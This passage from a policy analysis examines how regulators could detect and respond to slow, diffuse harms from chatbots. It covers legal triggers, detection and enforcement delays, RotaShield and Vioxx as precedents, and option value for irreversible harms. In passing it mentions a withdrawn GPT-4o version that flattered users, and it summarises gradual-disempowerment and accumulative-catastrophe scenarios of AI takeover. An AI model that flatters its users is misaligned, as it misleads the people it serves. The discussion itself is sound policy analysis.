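The table applies each law to the study of 2 million lonelier adults. The last column contains interpretations, since no court has decided such a case.

| Power | What opens it | Who can use it, and for what | Does the study qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk system | Provider must report; authorities can then restrict or recall the system | No |
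| AI Act, high-risk list | A risk equal to those already listed, in one of eight areas | Commission can add the use by delegated act | Probably not, because no area fits |
| AI Act, Articles 90 to 93 | A concrete identifiable risk at EU level | Scientific panel can send an alert; Commission can evaluate the model and seek changes or withdrawal | Possibly |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Developer must report; attorney general can seek penalties for violations | No |
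| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | Developer must report; the state can seek fines for violations | Probably not |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly date, for audits | Developer must have an independent audit | Probably not, if it defines harm as California does |
| FTC, unfair practices | Substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid and benefits do not outweigh | FTC can investigate and order a company to stop | Possibly, more easily for lost money than for loneliness |

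None of these laws would clearly oblige the company to tell anyone about the study, so the objection that regulators lack triggers is right about reporting duties. It is too strong about powers to act, because the Commission and the FTC could each open a case based on a good study. But they would have to find the study or pay for it themselves. The Digital Services Act's yearly assessments fill part of this gap in Europe.

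Lawmakers could close more of the gap with a modest amendment requiring companies to report any sustained rise in their counts of warning signs, even if they have not established that anyone suffered serious harm.

### Planning for change in advance

Lawmakers have several ways to prepare a rule for change before they know what the change will be:

- A review date obliges someone to look at the rule again. The AI Act has a yearly review of its lists, a wider evaluation due by August 2029 and a report on enforcement due by August 2031. Nobody has to change anything as a result.
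- A sunset clause ends a rule or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The fees that pay for much of US drug review expire every five years, and Congress used the 2007 renewal to let the FDA require safety studies after approval. The Commission's delegated powers under the AI Act also last five years, but they renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.
- A delegated power lets a regulator change details without new legislation. Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's powers at any time.
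- A signpost is a measurement that officials agree in advance to watch, with a level at which they will act.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) explains how to use signposts, with Dutch water management as the example. Planners estimate the conditions under which the current policy will stop working, identify measures that could replace it, and set a trigger early enough to leave time for the switch.

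The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Suppose officials want a stricter rule in force before 0.40% of users show signs of dependence, and the share is rising by 0.01 percentage points a month. If a new rule takes 15 months to prepare and adopt, they have to start when the share reaches 0.25%, or 0.22% if Parliament takes the extra three months to consider an objection. The AI Act has no signpost of this kind.

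McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) argue in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* that a government must both commit to reexamining a policy and arrange for the research that the reexamination will need. The AI Act meets the first requirement much better than the second, since the Commission's first review relied heavily on brief summaries of news reports.

The US limit on particles in the air is an example of an adjustable rule for a diffuse harm. Dirty air slightly raises the risk of death for millions of people, but doctors can rarely attribute a particular death to it. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the limits every five years with advice from an independent scientific committee. In 1971 the EPA limited airborne particles in general, and in 1987 it narrowed the rule to those small enough to inhale deeply.

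Researchers then followed about 8,000 adults in six cities for 14 to 16 years. They reported in 1993 that death rates were 26% higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. In 1997 the EPA set a separate limit for fine particles, a yearly average of 15 micrograms per cubic meter. It lowered the limit to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. Average levels of fine particles fell by about 40% between 2000 and 2022, although other rules and cleaner technology also contributed.

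The EPA's air pollution reviews worked partly because monitoring stations measured the pollution and long-term studies measured its effects. But the EPA kept missing its deadlines, and it finished the 1997 review only after the American Lung Association took it to court. A review date for AI would also need someone with the right to sue if the regulator missed it.

### Rules that tighten and loosen

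Planned adaptation can also remove rules. In 2006, the EPA kept its daily limit on coarser particles but dropped the yearly one because the evidence did not show that long-term exposure to them was harmful. Evidence has also led the EPA to tighten other limits.

The Digital Omnibus also tightened some rules and loosened others, but for different kinds of reasons. The European Union delayed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and because companies' costs were higher than expected. These may be good reasons, but they are not evidence that high-risk systems were safer than lawmakers had thought.

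The ban on nudification apps came closer to responding to evidence. The Commission's review found that the existing prohibitions did not cover AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Lawmakers were already considering the Omnibus when Grok users produced such images in large numbers, and they added a ban that took effect on December 2, 2026.

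The ban applies to systems designed to make these images and to systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce them. Providers must correct misuse that they observe or that others report. A recital ties the standard for safeguards to the state of the art, so that standard can rise as technology improves, without another amendment.

The ban on nudification started only about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. AI companions came up in the same review but received more monitoring instead of a ban. Weaker evidence on companions justifies some of the difference. But nudification also had identifiable victims, images that anyone could recognize, and a scandal that broke while a suitable bill was open.

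### Lobbying and legal uncertainty

Whenever a rule can be changed, interested groups can lobby over it. Lobbying is especially uneven when harm is diffuse, because the cost of a strict rule falls on a few companies that can afford lawyers, while its benefit is too small for most individual users to notice. Of the 409 organizations that responded to the Commission's consultation, 150 were companies and five were consumer organizations.

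Responses do not determine the Commission's decisions, and most respondents did not ask it to remove any use from the high-risk list. However, when people skipped the question about adding uses, the Commission counted them as satisfied with the list. A user whose social life had gradually shrunk was unlikely to fill in the form.

Adjustable rules also make it harder for companies to plan. The Omnibus, which delayed the deadline for high-risk systems by 16 months, appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24, 2026, nine days before the original deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that slower competitors could now put off spending. If this happens often, companies will learn to wait for the next delay. Vague terms add to the uncertainty. DLA Piper notes that industry has broadly criticized the definition of a serious incident, and the Commission published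 its draft guidance on it almost two months after the final version was due.

Fixed rules have drawbacks too. If lawmakers had made the list of prohibited uses permanent in 2024, nudification apps would not be on it. A law that nobody can adjust also encourages lobbying before it passes, when people know the least about the harm.

The best compromise is probably for legislation to fix the duties and the procedure, and let the regulator change only certain numbers. For example, the law could require every large chatbot company to measure dependence, and let a regulator set the level that calls for stronger safeguards within a specified range, so that companies would know the strictest level they might face. Anyone who wanted to loosen or tighten the level would have to publish the same kind of evidence, and either change would take effect only after a set notice period, except in an emergency.

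## Estimating how long harm goes unnoticed and uncorrected

A regulator with strong powers may still use them too late. If a harm grows for three years before anyone recognizes it, and the regulator takes two more years to act, people use the product for five years without protection. Critics consider this delay the main weakness of monitoring.

The delay has five parts, and each needs its own estimate:

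1. The harm accumulates until it is large enough to measure. Trials give a rough idea of how long this takes. If a four-week trial finds more attachment to a chatbot but no loss of well-being, any such loss either takes longer than four weeks or is too small for the trial to detect.
2. Someone records the harm. For incident reports, an analyst can compare the date when each problem began with the date when the report arrived. With a yearly survey, the average wait is six months, plus the time it takes to publish the results.
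3. Researchers identify the cause. A sample size calculation shows how many people they need to study, and the speed at which data arrive shows how long that will take. They can also rerun an old case to see when the evidence would have become clear.
4. A regulator acts. Past cases show how long this takes, but the estimate has to include unfinished cases, because an average of finished ones leaves out the slowest.
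5. The company complies. The regulator's decision usually sets a deadline.

The first three parts make up the detection lag, which is the time from when a harm starts to when someone who can act on it recognizes it. The parts can overlap, as when a regulator prepares a rule while researchers finish a study, so adding them up may overstate the total delay.

### What a delay costs while use is growing

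If a product has *N* users at the start and the number doubles every *d* months, total exposure after a delay of *t* months is:

exposure = *N* × (*d*/ln 2) × (2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> − 1)

Suppose a chatbot starts with 10 million users and doubles its user base every six months. After six months it has 20 million users, and total use has reached about 7.2 million years. After 30 months it has 320 million users, and total use has reached about 224 million years, which is 31 times as much in five times the time. If the chatbot seriously harmed one person for every 1,000 years of use, taking six months to correct the problem would mean about 7,200 victims, and taking 30 months would mean about 224,000.

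More than half of the exposure in the longer case comes in the last six months, so cutting six months from any part of the delay prevents more than half of the harm.

Few products keep doubling that fast. The number of EU users of ChatGPT's search function grew 54% in the year to September 2026. At that rate, a 30-month delay produces about eight times as much exposure as a six-month delay, compared with five times as much if usage doesn't grow.

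### RotaShield, a rare and distinctive injury

RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a 1999 report by the CDC, the US public health agency, gives the results of trials before licensing. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with one of 4,633 in the control group, which was not a statistically significant difference. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* puts the extra risk found later at about one case per 10,000 infants, so the vaccine would be expected to cause only about one extra case in the trials.

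Officials nevertheless knew what to look for. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the vaccine's label listed the obstruction as a possible reaction, and the national reporting system had a search term for it. The FDA also made the manufacturer pay for a follow-up study at the health provider Kaiser Permanente in Northern California.

The FDA licensed RotaShield on August 31, 1998. According to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, between December 18, 1998 and June 2, 1999, the vaccine reporting system received ten reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, after RotaShield, compared with four involving other vaccines in the previous eight years.

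By July 7, 1999, there were 15 reports. By chance, 14 to 16 infants would have developed the obstruction in the week after a dose, so the number was not alarming by itself. But doctors fail to report many cases, and 12 of the 15 infants had become ill within a week of vaccination. Early data from Kaiser and Minnesota also suggested a higher risk, although neither source had enough cases to be conclusive.

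On July 16, less than 11 months after licensing, CDC recommended postponing vaccination until November. It expected more data within months, and the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm.

By the end of the year, the system had received 112 reports of cases that began before mid-August. Publicity probably prompted many of these reports. A larger study found that infants were 37 times more likely to develop the obstruction three to seven days after their first dose than infants who had not received the vaccine. The manufacturer had already withdrawn RotaShield in October.

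### Vioxx, a small increase in a common illness

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller used mainly for arthritis, on May 20, 1999, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Merck, which made Vioxx, ran a trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 patients took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that the FDA received the results in June 2000. About 0.5% of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group.

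VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen rather than a placebo, so the higher rate of heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx could mean that Vioxx caused them or that naproxen prevented them. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, notes that the trial's investigators suggested the second explanation. Vioxx's label did not carry a warning about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002. In September 2004, a placebo-controlled trial found a higher risk after 18 months of treatment, and Merck withdrew the drug.

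Vioxx had been on sale for more than five years, and over 80 million people had taken it. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the drug may have caused 1.3 million additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That figure is probably too high, because it applies the risk from a long trial to everyone who took the drug, including people who used it for a few weeks.

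The patients in the early Vioxx trials also differed from the people who later took the drug. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that the trials enrolled few patients with heart disease. In Western Australia in 2000, 68.8% of older patients prescribed arthritis drugs were also prescribed drugs for heart and circulatory disease.

Doctors' reports were little help, because heart attacks are common among older people and one more gave a doctor little reason to suspect a painkiller like Vioxx. Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested whether British medical records could have revealed the risk. They compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier months. This method showed a clear link with only the first two years of data. Comparing patients who had such an event with similar patients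 who didn't required three years of data to show the link.

The researchers knew which drug and which illness to examine, so a real monitoring system might have taken longer. Better records would also have removed only part of the delay, because most of it came from the dispute over what VIGOR's results meant and how to respond. The FDA had those results 13 months after approving Vioxx, and the drug stayed on sale for another 51 months.

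### Which case diffuse AI harms resemble

Most diffuse AI harms are more like Vioxx's than RotaShield's. Loneliness and depression were common before chatbots, so a small increase is hard to see, and no individual case points to the cause. The CDC says RotaShield's risk was discovered quickly because the injury was unusual, appeared soon after vaccination, and occurred often enough for its systems to detect. It warns that disorders with a slow or delayed onset are harder to evaluate.

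The month-long ChatGPT trial had no group without a chatbot, just as VIGOR had no placebo group. Companies can also offer an innocent explanation for any link between heavy use and loneliness, as VIGOR's investigators did for the heart attacks.

In some ways, AI regulators are worse off than the FDA was with Vioxx. Pharmacies and doctors record prescriptions, and a heart attack happens on an identifiable date. The faster of the two British methods works best for a sudden illness and a drug that people start and stop, so it is poorly suited to studying someone who talks to a chatbot every night and gradually sees less of friends. Vioxx also remained the same molecule from 1999 to 2004, whereas a chatbot's model may change several times a year.

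In other ways they are better off. A company can randomly assign millions of users to different versions within days and replace a faulty version for everyone at once. It also has a record of each user's activity. If regulators could get these data and link them to repeated surveys, they might detect a small effect much sooner than the FDA detected the harm from Vioxx.

A few AI harms may be more like RotaShield's. If a new feature caused a distinctive kind of delusion within days, doctors might quickly notice a cluster of cases.

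### How long Digital Services Act cases take

The European Commission's enforcement log gives dates for the fourth part of the delay. The table measures each case from its formal opening to its final decision, counting both fines and binding commitments as final decisions. The last column shows how many complete seven-week periods fit into each case, because the ChatGPT model that OpenAI replaced in October 2025 was seven weeks old. This is only one interval, so the column is a rough guide to how many model versions could be released and replaced during a case.

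| Case | Opened | Months to preliminary finding | Months to final decision | Seven-week periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | April 2024 | None issued | 3 (commitments) | 2 |
| Temu, illegal products | October 2024 | 9 | 19 (fine) | 11 |
| TikTok, advertisement archive | February 2024 | 15 | 22 (commitments) | 13 |
| X, first case | December 2023 | 7 | 24 (fine) | 14 |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | 15 | 28 (fine) | 17 |
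| Meta, reporting tools | April 2024 | 18 | 31 (commitments) | 19 |
| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | 31 | Pending | 19 so far |
| TikTok, repeated videos | February 2024 | 33 | Pending | 20 so far |
| X, Grok | January 2026 | Pending | Pending | 6 so far |

The case closest to a diffuse harm, TikTok's repeated videos, took the longest to reach a preliminary finding. Even if developers replaced their models only every three months, about ten versions would have appeared in the time the Commission took to reach its preliminary finding on Meta's scam advertisements. A decision about a single version of a chatbot would be out of date when it was issued, so the Commission would have to address a practice that continues from one version to the next, such as training on users' approval.

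Compliance adds time. The European Commission gave Meta four months to carry out its commitments on reporting illegal content (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, press release, November 30, 2026). The Commission fined Temu in May 2026 for a poor risk assessment from 2024. In October it accepted Temu's plan to improve, and the company had four more months to carry it out, according to EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026). If Temu meets that deadline, it will have fixed the problem 28 months after the case opened.

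The Act sets no deadline for finishing a case (datalawgy, *DSA tracker #8*). Staffing is also limited. The Commission hired 51 people to work on the Act in 2024, when it sent about 100 requests for information and opened nine proceedings (Euronews, 2025). *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (DSA Observatory, 2025) attributes the slow pace partly to the law's complexity and also considers the influence of geopolitics. The Commission, however, described its enforcement as "swift and decisive" (Virkkunen, 2025, *Parliamentary question*). It issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025.

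### Four ways to shorten the delay

An invented example shows how much each remedy could achieve. Suppose a harm takes three months to become measurable, another six to be recorded and another 12 to be traced to a chatbot. The regulator then takes 24 months to act and the company four to comply, for a total of 49 months. If the chatbot starts with 10 million users and grows by 54% a year, it will accumulate about 112 million person-years of use in that time.

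**Faster data access** shortens the second and third parts. If it cut their combined length from 18 months to nine, exposure would fall by a third. The EU now has a portal where researchers can apply for platform data, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*. Regulators would have to pay staff to vet applicants, and companies would have to build secure ways to share data. The greatest drawback is the loss of privacy, because researchers studying dependence need access to intimate conversations and, ideally, the same people's health records.

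**Interim measures** restrict a product while the investigation continues. If they took effect after three months instead of 24, exposure would fall by almost two-thirds. On the day the Commission opened its case against TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, it threatened to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days, and according to Cullen International (2024), it later agreed to withdraw them from the EU permanently. But the Act reserves interim measures for urgent risks of serious damage, and such a risk would be hard to show for a harm that builds up over years.

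Acting early can also do harm. Suspending RotaShield did little harm in the United States, where rotavirus killed about 20 children a year, compared with an estimated 600,000 worldwide. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* explains that withdrawing the vaccine delayed efforts against the disease in other countries, and that later vaccines first had to pass large safety trials. Suspending a chatbot could similarly take away support from people who have no good alternative.

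**Default limits** keep a product's user base small until the data arrive. In the example, holding the chatbot at 10 million users until the study was finished, 21 months after release, would cut total exposure roughly in half. Ten million users are more than enough for most of the studies described earlier. But if the chatbot turned out to be harmless, people would have lost 54 million years of use over the same 49 months. A limit on new products would also protect established competitors, whose own chatbots might be no safer. A limit makes most sense for a feature with a specific warning sign, such as a poor score on a test of emotional reliance.

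**Leading indicators** are early signs that tend to appear before the harm, such as a growing preference for confiding in AI. Counting these signs weekly instead of waiting six months for a survey could reduce exposure in the example by almost a quarter. They are cheap to collect but can give false alarms, since many people who grow attached to a chatbot may never become lonelier. A regulator that restricted products on this evidence alone would sometimes restrict harmless ones, and companies would learn to keep the indicator low.

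A regulator can use a weak early sign to prepare without restricting anything. The five cases in RotaShield's trials did not justify refusing a license, but because of them officials arranged a follow-up study before the first infant received the vaccine outside a trial. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to recruit a survey panel and agree on access to the logs before launch, though some of these studies would find nothing.

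## When harm cannot be undone

A long delay does less damage if correcting the product also ends the harm. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, users stopped receiving its replies within about a day. Some withdrawals would do much less to end the harm, and in those cases evidence collected after release may come too late to help.

"Irreversible" needs a definition because, as Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, any loss is irreversible in a sense, since time runs in one direction. Someone who spends an evening with a chatbot instead of a friend can't get that evening back, but can probably see the friend the next week. A more practical question for a regulator is what would remain if it ordered the company to withdraw the product tomorrow. People might still be running the model, they might be unable to manage without it, or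 they might stop using it and stay harmed.

### What a withdrawal can leave behind

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot delete or replace the copies on other people's computers, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. If the European Commission ordered a recall, the developer could stop offering the model and hosting companies could remove it, but private copies would still work. A corrected version would reach only the people who chose to install it.

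The fact that open weights can't be recalled matters less for diffuse harms than for weapons. Someone trying to make a pathogen needs only one copy of a model, but a diffuse harm needs many users. Most people reach AI through an app or website whose operator a regulator can identify. The regulator could end most of the use by ordering those operators to stop offering the model, even though the weights would remain available. Open weights also help researchers study these harms. Kirk and colleagues relied on an open model to build the friendlier and colder versions in their trials.

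Dependence is harder to reverse by order. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) suggest that once secondary schools use chatbots widely, they may be unable to stop, even after it becomes clear that students learn less. They assume in their economic model that each sector has some chance of being unable to return to the old technology, but they do not measure that chance.

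Railways offer some historical evidence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the width of railway tracks to show how early decisions can constrain a whole industry. An act of Parliament set the standard width in Britain in 1846, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one width become standard in the United States. But that standard replaced more than 20 others, so railways abandoned entrenched choices when the reason was strong enough.

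People may gradually lose the ability to go back to working without AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms and workers will stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, even before it does. A hospital that had trained nobody to read scans in ten years could not return to human readers within a month of finding its software faulty.

Lasting damage is the most familiar of these problems. Withdrawing Vioxx prevented further heart attacks but did nothing for people who had already had one. The evidence on whether chatbots' effects last is mixed. More than half of the immediate effect of a persuasive chat with GPT-4o had faded a month later. Heavy involvement with Character.AI tended to last for about a year, but those users still had the app, so we don't know what would happen if they lost it. Lost skills probably fall between permanent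 and temporary harm. Someone who didn't learn to write at 15 can still learn at 25, but with less free time and no teacher.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have worked out how to treat irreversible decisions. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. The city can postpone the road and still build it later, but it can't get the old forest back once the road is built. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes the same kind of choice. The advantage of waiting is called quasi-option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open because we may learn something before we have to decide.

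Suppose a chatbot brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it also causes harm worth 40 per period, and one period of use reveals whether it does.

If the company releases the chatbot to everyone now, the expected value of the first period is 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2. If the chatbot proves harmless, which is 80% likely, it brings another 10 in the second period, and this adds 8 on average. If it proves harmful, the regulator orders its withdrawal, and the result depends on what the withdrawal leaves behind:

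- If the harm stops, the second period costs nothing more, and the total is 2 + 8 = 10.
- If people keep using the chatbot, because the weights are public or because they can't do without it, the benefit and the harm both continue. The second period then brings a net loss of 30 with a probability of 20%, or 6 on average, and the total is 4.
- If people stop using the chatbot but the damage persists, the loss is 40 with a probability of 20%, or 8 on average. The total is 2.

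Alternatively, the regulator could make everyone wait for one period while researchers run a conclusive test. Society would lose the first period's benefit and use the chatbot in the second period only if it was harmless, for an expected benefit of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

A third possibility is to release the chatbot to 5% of users first. The first period is then worth only 0.1. If those users' experience reveals whether the chatbot is harmful, everyone gets a harmless chatbot in the second period, which adds 8. If the damage persists, it affects only 5% of people and lowers the total by 0.4 on average, to 7.7.

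| Choice | Harm stops at withdrawal | Use and harm both continue | Damage persists without use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Wait for a conclusive test | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait for a test that reveals nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Release to 5%, who reveal any harm | 8.1 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| Release to 5%, with a 5% chance of revealing harm | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Immediate release is best if withdrawal works. Otherwise, waiting for the test is best. The choice also depends on how likely harm is. Waiting beats full release only when the probability of harm exceeds 25% if withdrawal works, about 14% if use continues after withdrawal, and 12.5% if damage persists.

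Waiting is worth 8 with a conclusive test but only 2 without one, since it then just postpones the same gamble. The difference, 6, is the quasi-option value. A planner who looked only at averages would overlook this value and release the chatbot at once, because the expected gain is 2 in each period. Henry proved that replacing uncertain outcomes with their averages leads to too many irreversible decisions, even for someone who doesn't dislike risk.

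However, quasi-option value does not always justify waiting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's own warning that an irreversible action may still be the right one. If the chance of harm in the example were 5%, immediate release would be worth 15.5 even if damage persisted, compared with 9.5 for waiting.

Quasi-option value may also be small in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified saving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Few other studies have estimated it.

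### Whether learning requires release

The example depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann call learning "independent" if it can happen without the irreversible step, as when biologists study an uncut forest. It is "dependent" if only that step provides the information, as when a company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. They thought independent learning was often the more realistic assumption for environmental harm, but they accept that the case for some use is stronger if only use can reveal the harm.

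Economists have since had the same disagreement about AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about harm as time passes, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. In their model, adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. Adoption should also be slower for a technology that improves faster, partly because the possible damage grows with its capabilities.

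*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that society can discover harms only through use, and finds that this generally favors faster adoption, especially if adoption can be reversed. With the numbers in the example, a reversible release would be worthwhile even if harm were 30% likely. The first period would bring an expected loss of 2, but society would learn whether to keep the chatbot, and the expected value over both periods would be 5.

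Gans also assumes that the chance of detecting harm equals the share of people who use the product. A release to 5% would then usually fail to detect harm, so the regulator would let everyone have the chatbot, and the release would be worth about 2.4 instead of 7.7. If damage persists, the best first stage under this assumption covers half of all users and is worth only 4.

For a service with 100 million users, this is too pessimistic about many harms, because 5% of users is 5 million people, enough to detect quite small effects. It may be too optimistic about harms that appear only when whole communities use a product. A staged release also wouldn't work for public weights, because the first 5% of users could pass them to everyone else.

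In both models, a period without signs of harm counts as evidence of safety. For diffuse harms, this is the least convincing part. A year without such signs is weak evidence if nobody was measuring loneliness, or if the harm takes three years to appear.

Learning about diffuse harms usually involves both kinds. A trial before release can detect growing attachment, but effects on a profession or on public debate appear only with wide use. A country that delays can sometimes learn from use elsewhere, which makes the learning independent for that country, though people elsewhere bear the risk. Sometimes nobody can learn anything in time. The OECD's chapter concludes that delay then gains nothing, which is why waiting for an uninformative test never beats immediate release in the table.

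### How small harms could lead to a permanent loss

The examples so far concern damage that is lasting but limited. Some researchers think slow harms could add up to a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden disaster caused by one extremely powerful system with an accumulative disaster, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a further shock causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative type with a thought experiment set in 2040. Fake media have damaged public trust, household devices have become easy to hack, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust prevents a joint response,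 and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity, but argues that today's world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. Interconnection is a good reason to expect trouble to spread quickly, but it doesn't explain why people could never rebuild afterward. The pandemic disrupted economies around the world, and most of them recovered.

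Kulveit and colleagues offer a better explanation of why a loss might be permanent. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. Labor receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. A government can't entirely ignore its citizens if it relies on their taxes and on human soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

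If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, each company and government would have a reason to use it, and the need for people would shrink. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens, and governments that live on taxes from AI companies might too. People could remain comfortable for a long time while losing influence, but the strikes, protests and votes they would need to reverse the change would become less effective as it went on.

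Some remedies could make things worse. If the state supported everyone who had lost a job to AI, people would become more dependent on the government at a time when it needed them less.

This argument describes a mechanism but doesn't show how probable it is. It requires AI to replace people in most kinds of work, including policing and administration. A country that had only lost many jobs would still have voters who could change its laws. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter definition of permanent disempowerment, in which surviving humans have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. People delegate decisions all the time while keeping the power to take them back, so the loss of ways to undo delegation is a more useful warning sign than the amount of delegation.

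Neither argument is a reason to give up monitoring. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Kulveit and colleagues want to track AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions made by AI, and the complexity of legislation. But these measures are useful only while the people reading them can still act. A signpost for lost influence therefore has to trigger a response earlier, and on weaker evidence, than a signpost for loneliness.

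### Social resistance and the cost of delay

Jedlička objects that both accounts leave out how people react. In them, each change makes the next one worse, and hardly anyone fights back. But workers have fought back before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have since used collective bargaining and strikes to win limits on AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organizing than earlier generations were. The EU's labor protections and China's control over its companies could also lead to quite different outcomes from those in the United States, which makes a loss of influence everywhere at once less likely.

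Jedlička's alternative is not very comforting, since it includes serious social conflict, possibly before the most capable AI arrives. Jedlička also concedes that the machine breakers had little lasting effect. Resistance depends on people noticing the harm. A writer who loses a contract knows whom to blame, but someone who hasn't noticed their judgment gradually weakening has no reason to join a protest. Adaptation is therefore a good answer to fears about jobs, but not to fears about harms that stay invisible until people have lost the means to correct them.

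Another reply is that delay also causes irreversible losses. If a chatbot would have comforted a lonely person this winter, releasing it next year does not undo this winter's loneliness. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that waiting can eliminate an opportunity altogether, and that people often lose a lot by delaying actions that would have done good. The withdrawal of RotaShield caused a loss of this kind outside the United States.

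The OECD's chapter finds the same problem in climate policy, where money spent on controls may be unrecoverable, but the warming that happens while governments wait is also irreversible. A fair comparison has to count both. In the example, waiting therefore brings no benefit in the first period, yet it is still the better choice when withdrawal fails and a good test exists. If the chatbot's benefits were 20 per period instead of 10, immediate release would be worth 20 even with persistent damage, compared with 16 for waiting.

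### When to set a limit without a test

The reasoning supports a fairly narrow rule. A regulator should limit a product before release, even though no test can measure the harm, if all of these are true:

1. Withdrawing the product later would leave most of the harm in place.
2. There is a specific reason to expect the harm, such as a poor score on a propensity test or damage from a similar product.
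3. The limit would produce information, or would preserve a way to go back.
4. The expected harm it prevents is larger than the benefit people lose while it lasts.

*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes such a limit as a premium for staying flexible while new information comes in. In the example, the premium is the expected gain of 2 that society gives up in the first period. Kolt argues that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give more weight to the worst outcomes, which would justify a higher premium than a simple average suggests. This extra weight is reasonable for harms with a known mechanism, but regulators who applied it to every imaginable harm would approve almost nothing.

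The right limit on release depends on how people can learn about the harm. If a trial with paid volunteers would settle the question, the company can wait for the results. If only real use would settle it, the limit should be the smallest release that could reveal the harm. If neither would reveal anything in time, the regulator should try to make the harm easier to reverse. In the example, making withdrawal work raises the value of immediate release from 4 to 10 when people can't do without the chatbot, and from 2 to 10 when damage would persist, so it is worth up to 6 in the first case and 8 in the second.

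The table applies the rule to four invented cases.

| Case | What withdrawal would leave | Sensible limit |
|---|---|---|
| An update to a hosted chatbot that may flatter users | Very little | None beyond the usual tests and staged rollout |
| Public weights for a companion model that scored badly on emotional reliance | Working copies of the model | Access only through the company's servers until a study is finished |
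| An AI tutor for every secondary school | Students with missing skills, and teachers with no other lesson plans | Some schools first, with regular lessons and exams without AI |
| AI that decides most cases at a public agency | An agency with nobody able to take over | Enough trained staff to decide cases and overrule the AI |

The limit on the tutor resembles a proposal by Acemoglu and Lensman to keep a new technology out of the sectors where it could do the most damage until the risk looks low enough. They argue that companies will otherwise adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. Delay alone would do little for the public agency, because it would start losing trained staff whenever the system arrived. Paying people to keep deciding some cases themselves would preserve the agency's ability to work without the system.

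Such limits will be hard to maintain. Kulveit and colleagues expect most restrictions on AI's influence to be stopgaps, because the more money a restriction costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and a country that restricts AI alone may fall behind others. Limits on a single product or use cost less, so they are more likely to last.

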